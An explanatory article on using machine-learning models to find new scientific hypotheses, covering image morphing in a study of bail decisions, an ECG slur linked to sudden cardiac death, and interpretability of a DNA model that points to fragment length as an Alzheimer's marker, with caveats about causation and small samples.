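In *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, a talk to economists, Obermeyer describes the problem with the knee study as a missing step. He says medical discoveries have often begun when a doctor noticed that some feature X went along with a disease Y, asked what cause W could produce both, and tested the idea. A network can establish a very robust correlation with Y, but it doesn't identify an X to reason about. For images, Shapley values and heat maps usually don't identify one either.

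In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a general procedure for identifying the features a black-box model uses to make its predictions. They applied it to a non-medical example, American judges deciding whom to jail before trial. Those decisions should depend on the risk the defendant poses.

1. Train a network to predict the outcome from raw data. Theirs predicted the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone, and it accounted for between a quarter and nearly a half of the variation that anyone could predict.
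2. Check that the signal is new. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied barely reduced the network's predictive power when the researchers controlled for them.
3. Take a real image and alter it little by little in the direction that raises the network's prediction. This is called morphing, and it produces pairs of faces that are almost identical except for whatever the network uses.
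4. Show the pairs to people outside the research team, pay them for guessing which face has the higher prediction, and tell them whether they were right. Then ask them to describe the difference. The participants started slightly above chance and reached nearly 70%.
5. Ask other people to rate real photographs for the feature that the first group named, and test in a regression whether the ratings are associated with the network's predictions and with the real decisions.
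6. Hold that feature constant in new morphs and start again from step 4.

The first round produced the feature "well-groomed" and the second "heavy-faced". Judges had jailed defendants with either feature less often. The quarter of defendants who looked least groomed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to go to jail than the quarter who looked most groomed, and the least heavy-faced quarter were 7 points more likely than the most heavy-faced. The difference between defendants arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

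The fourth step protects against what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the Rorschach problem. Researchers who study their own morphs may project their ideas onto them, as people do with ink blots. The doctors in Münster noticed this tendency in themselves when they tried to explain the curves of their intensive-care model. If strangers independently name the same feature, it is more likely to be in the images.

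These steps establish an association. To test for an effect, the researchers ran an experiment in which volunteers played the judge and saw criminal records with mug shots that a computer had randomly morphed to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. The volunteers jailed the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often. This shows that appearance affected the volunteers' decisions, and it makes an effect on real judges more believable. Medical researchers usually can't run such an experiment, because nobody can randomly assign heart damage to patients.

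### A slur in the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues used a version of this procedure to study sudden cardiac death, which kills about 300,000 Americans a year. An implanted defibrillator can shock the heart out of a lethal rhythm, but doctors have trouble deciding who needs one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart pumps per beat. Many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had the test, and 30% to 40% of implanted defibrillators never fire.

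Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports results the team published in *Nature* in June 2026. The team trained and tested a network on more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients, linked to death certificates. The network flagged 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of those patients died suddenly each year, compared with 4.6% of patients flagged by the ultrasound test. Among 10,000 patients, the network would flag about 220, and about 15 of them would die suddenly within a year. The ultrasound test would not flag about 190 of those 220. The network also worked on separate data from the United States and Taiwan, which makes a shortcut like the metal tokens much less likely.

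To see what the network used, the team built a second network that generates ECGs and morphed a low-risk patient's trace step by step into a high-risk one. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but one was new. In lead aVL, the falling edge of the main spike was slightly slurred. To test this finding, the researchers again needed a few readable measurements. Obermeyer's talk describes how they measured the slur, using the speed at which the trace falls and how abruptly that speed changes. These measurements predicted sudden death and dangerous heart rhythms in Sweden, Taiwan and California.

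The slur itself presumably kills nobody. The team's hypothesis is that a third factor lies behind both:

slurred wave ← scarring in the heart muscle → sudden death

A common cause, which distorted the odds ratio in earlier examples such as smoking and diet, would be the discovery here. Fine scars spread through the muscle could scatter the electrical wave, and in a simple simulation, adding obstacles changed the wave in the expected direction. The team also had magnetic resonance scans for some patients. According to the talk, these showed scarring in only a third of the high-risk patients and in none of the others.

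This is a plausible mechanism with some direct evidence, which is more than the knee or retina studies have. The HDL theory had about as much support before anyone tested it. Obermeyer says the link to scarring is preliminary until biopsies confirm it. Even if the link is real, a defibrillator might not help the newly flagged patients, since some might die in ways a shock can't prevent. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who was not involved, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors use the finding to choose candidates. Patient Care Online (2026) likewise advises primary care doctors that randomised trials are needed before the finding changes practice. Obermeyer himself suggests only that a high-risk ECG could be a reason to order the established tests.

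### Looking inside a model of DNA fragments

Morphing changes only the network's inputs and does not examine its internal workings. Two companies, Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, and Prima Mente, which builds models of biology, worked together to examine the inside of a model.

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. This DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights, on a large collection of human DNA that included such fragments. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of them patients. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, rising to 97% in combination with protein markers.

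Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the companies' three-stage search for the basis of the predictions. For each DNA fragment, the last layer of Pleiades produces a long list of numbers, which the classifier uses.

First, the researchers trained probes, which are very small models that each predict one known property from those numbers. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. A probe shows only that the numbers contain the information, and the classifier might not use it.

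Second, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list of numbers x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in one fragment. Training forces almost all the strengths to be zero in each fragment, so each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing, whereas a single number in the original list may be involved in many.

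Third, they estimated how much the classifier's output would change if each feature's strength changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Others had used fragment length to detect cancer, but had not used it systematically to detect Alzheimer's.

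Fragment length is biologically meaningful because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with about 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) on each spool, or about 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. A shorter fragment may come from DNA that was packed or cut abnormally. The model's internal numbers changed in a distinctive way near 147 and 167 base pairs.

#### From nine features to a logistic regression

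The researchers then built a classifier without Pleiades, using only fragment lengths. They computed seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than one spool, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. They converted each person's values into ranks to reduce differences between laboratories, then selected predictors on each of 100 resampled versions of the training data. They used the eleven predictors selected in at least 90 of the versions in a logistic regression.

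They tested it on 25 people from a different study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. For comparison, they built classifiers in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types had released the DNA.

| Predictors | AUC in the 25 other people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56–0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29–0.79) |
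| Cell types | 0.54 (0.31–0.78) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66–0.97) |

Fragment length performed best of the three single types, but with 25 people the intervals overlap widely, and the true AUC could be excellent or barely above chance. The training group was also small, with about 40 patients for 11 predictors chosen from thousands of candidates. The same predictors were selected 90 times out of 100, which is much more consistent than the brain-scan model for acromegaly. But all 100 versions came from the same 81 people, so resampling can't reveal whether a pattern is peculiar to them.

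The classifier did no better than chance on a set of Parkinson's patients (AUC 0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that fails on new data would give the same result, so the Parkinson's test is informative only if the Alzheimer's result is replicated in larger groups. Goodfire says such studies are under way.

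Goodfire also warns that the features show what drives the predictions, and that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease. If one group's blood had waited longer before processing, for example, its DNA might have broken up differently, and fragment length would be a confounder like the metal token. So far the project has found an association and suggested a cause. Establishing a mechanism would require finding out which cells release the short fragments in Alzheimer's patients, and why their DNA breaks in those places.
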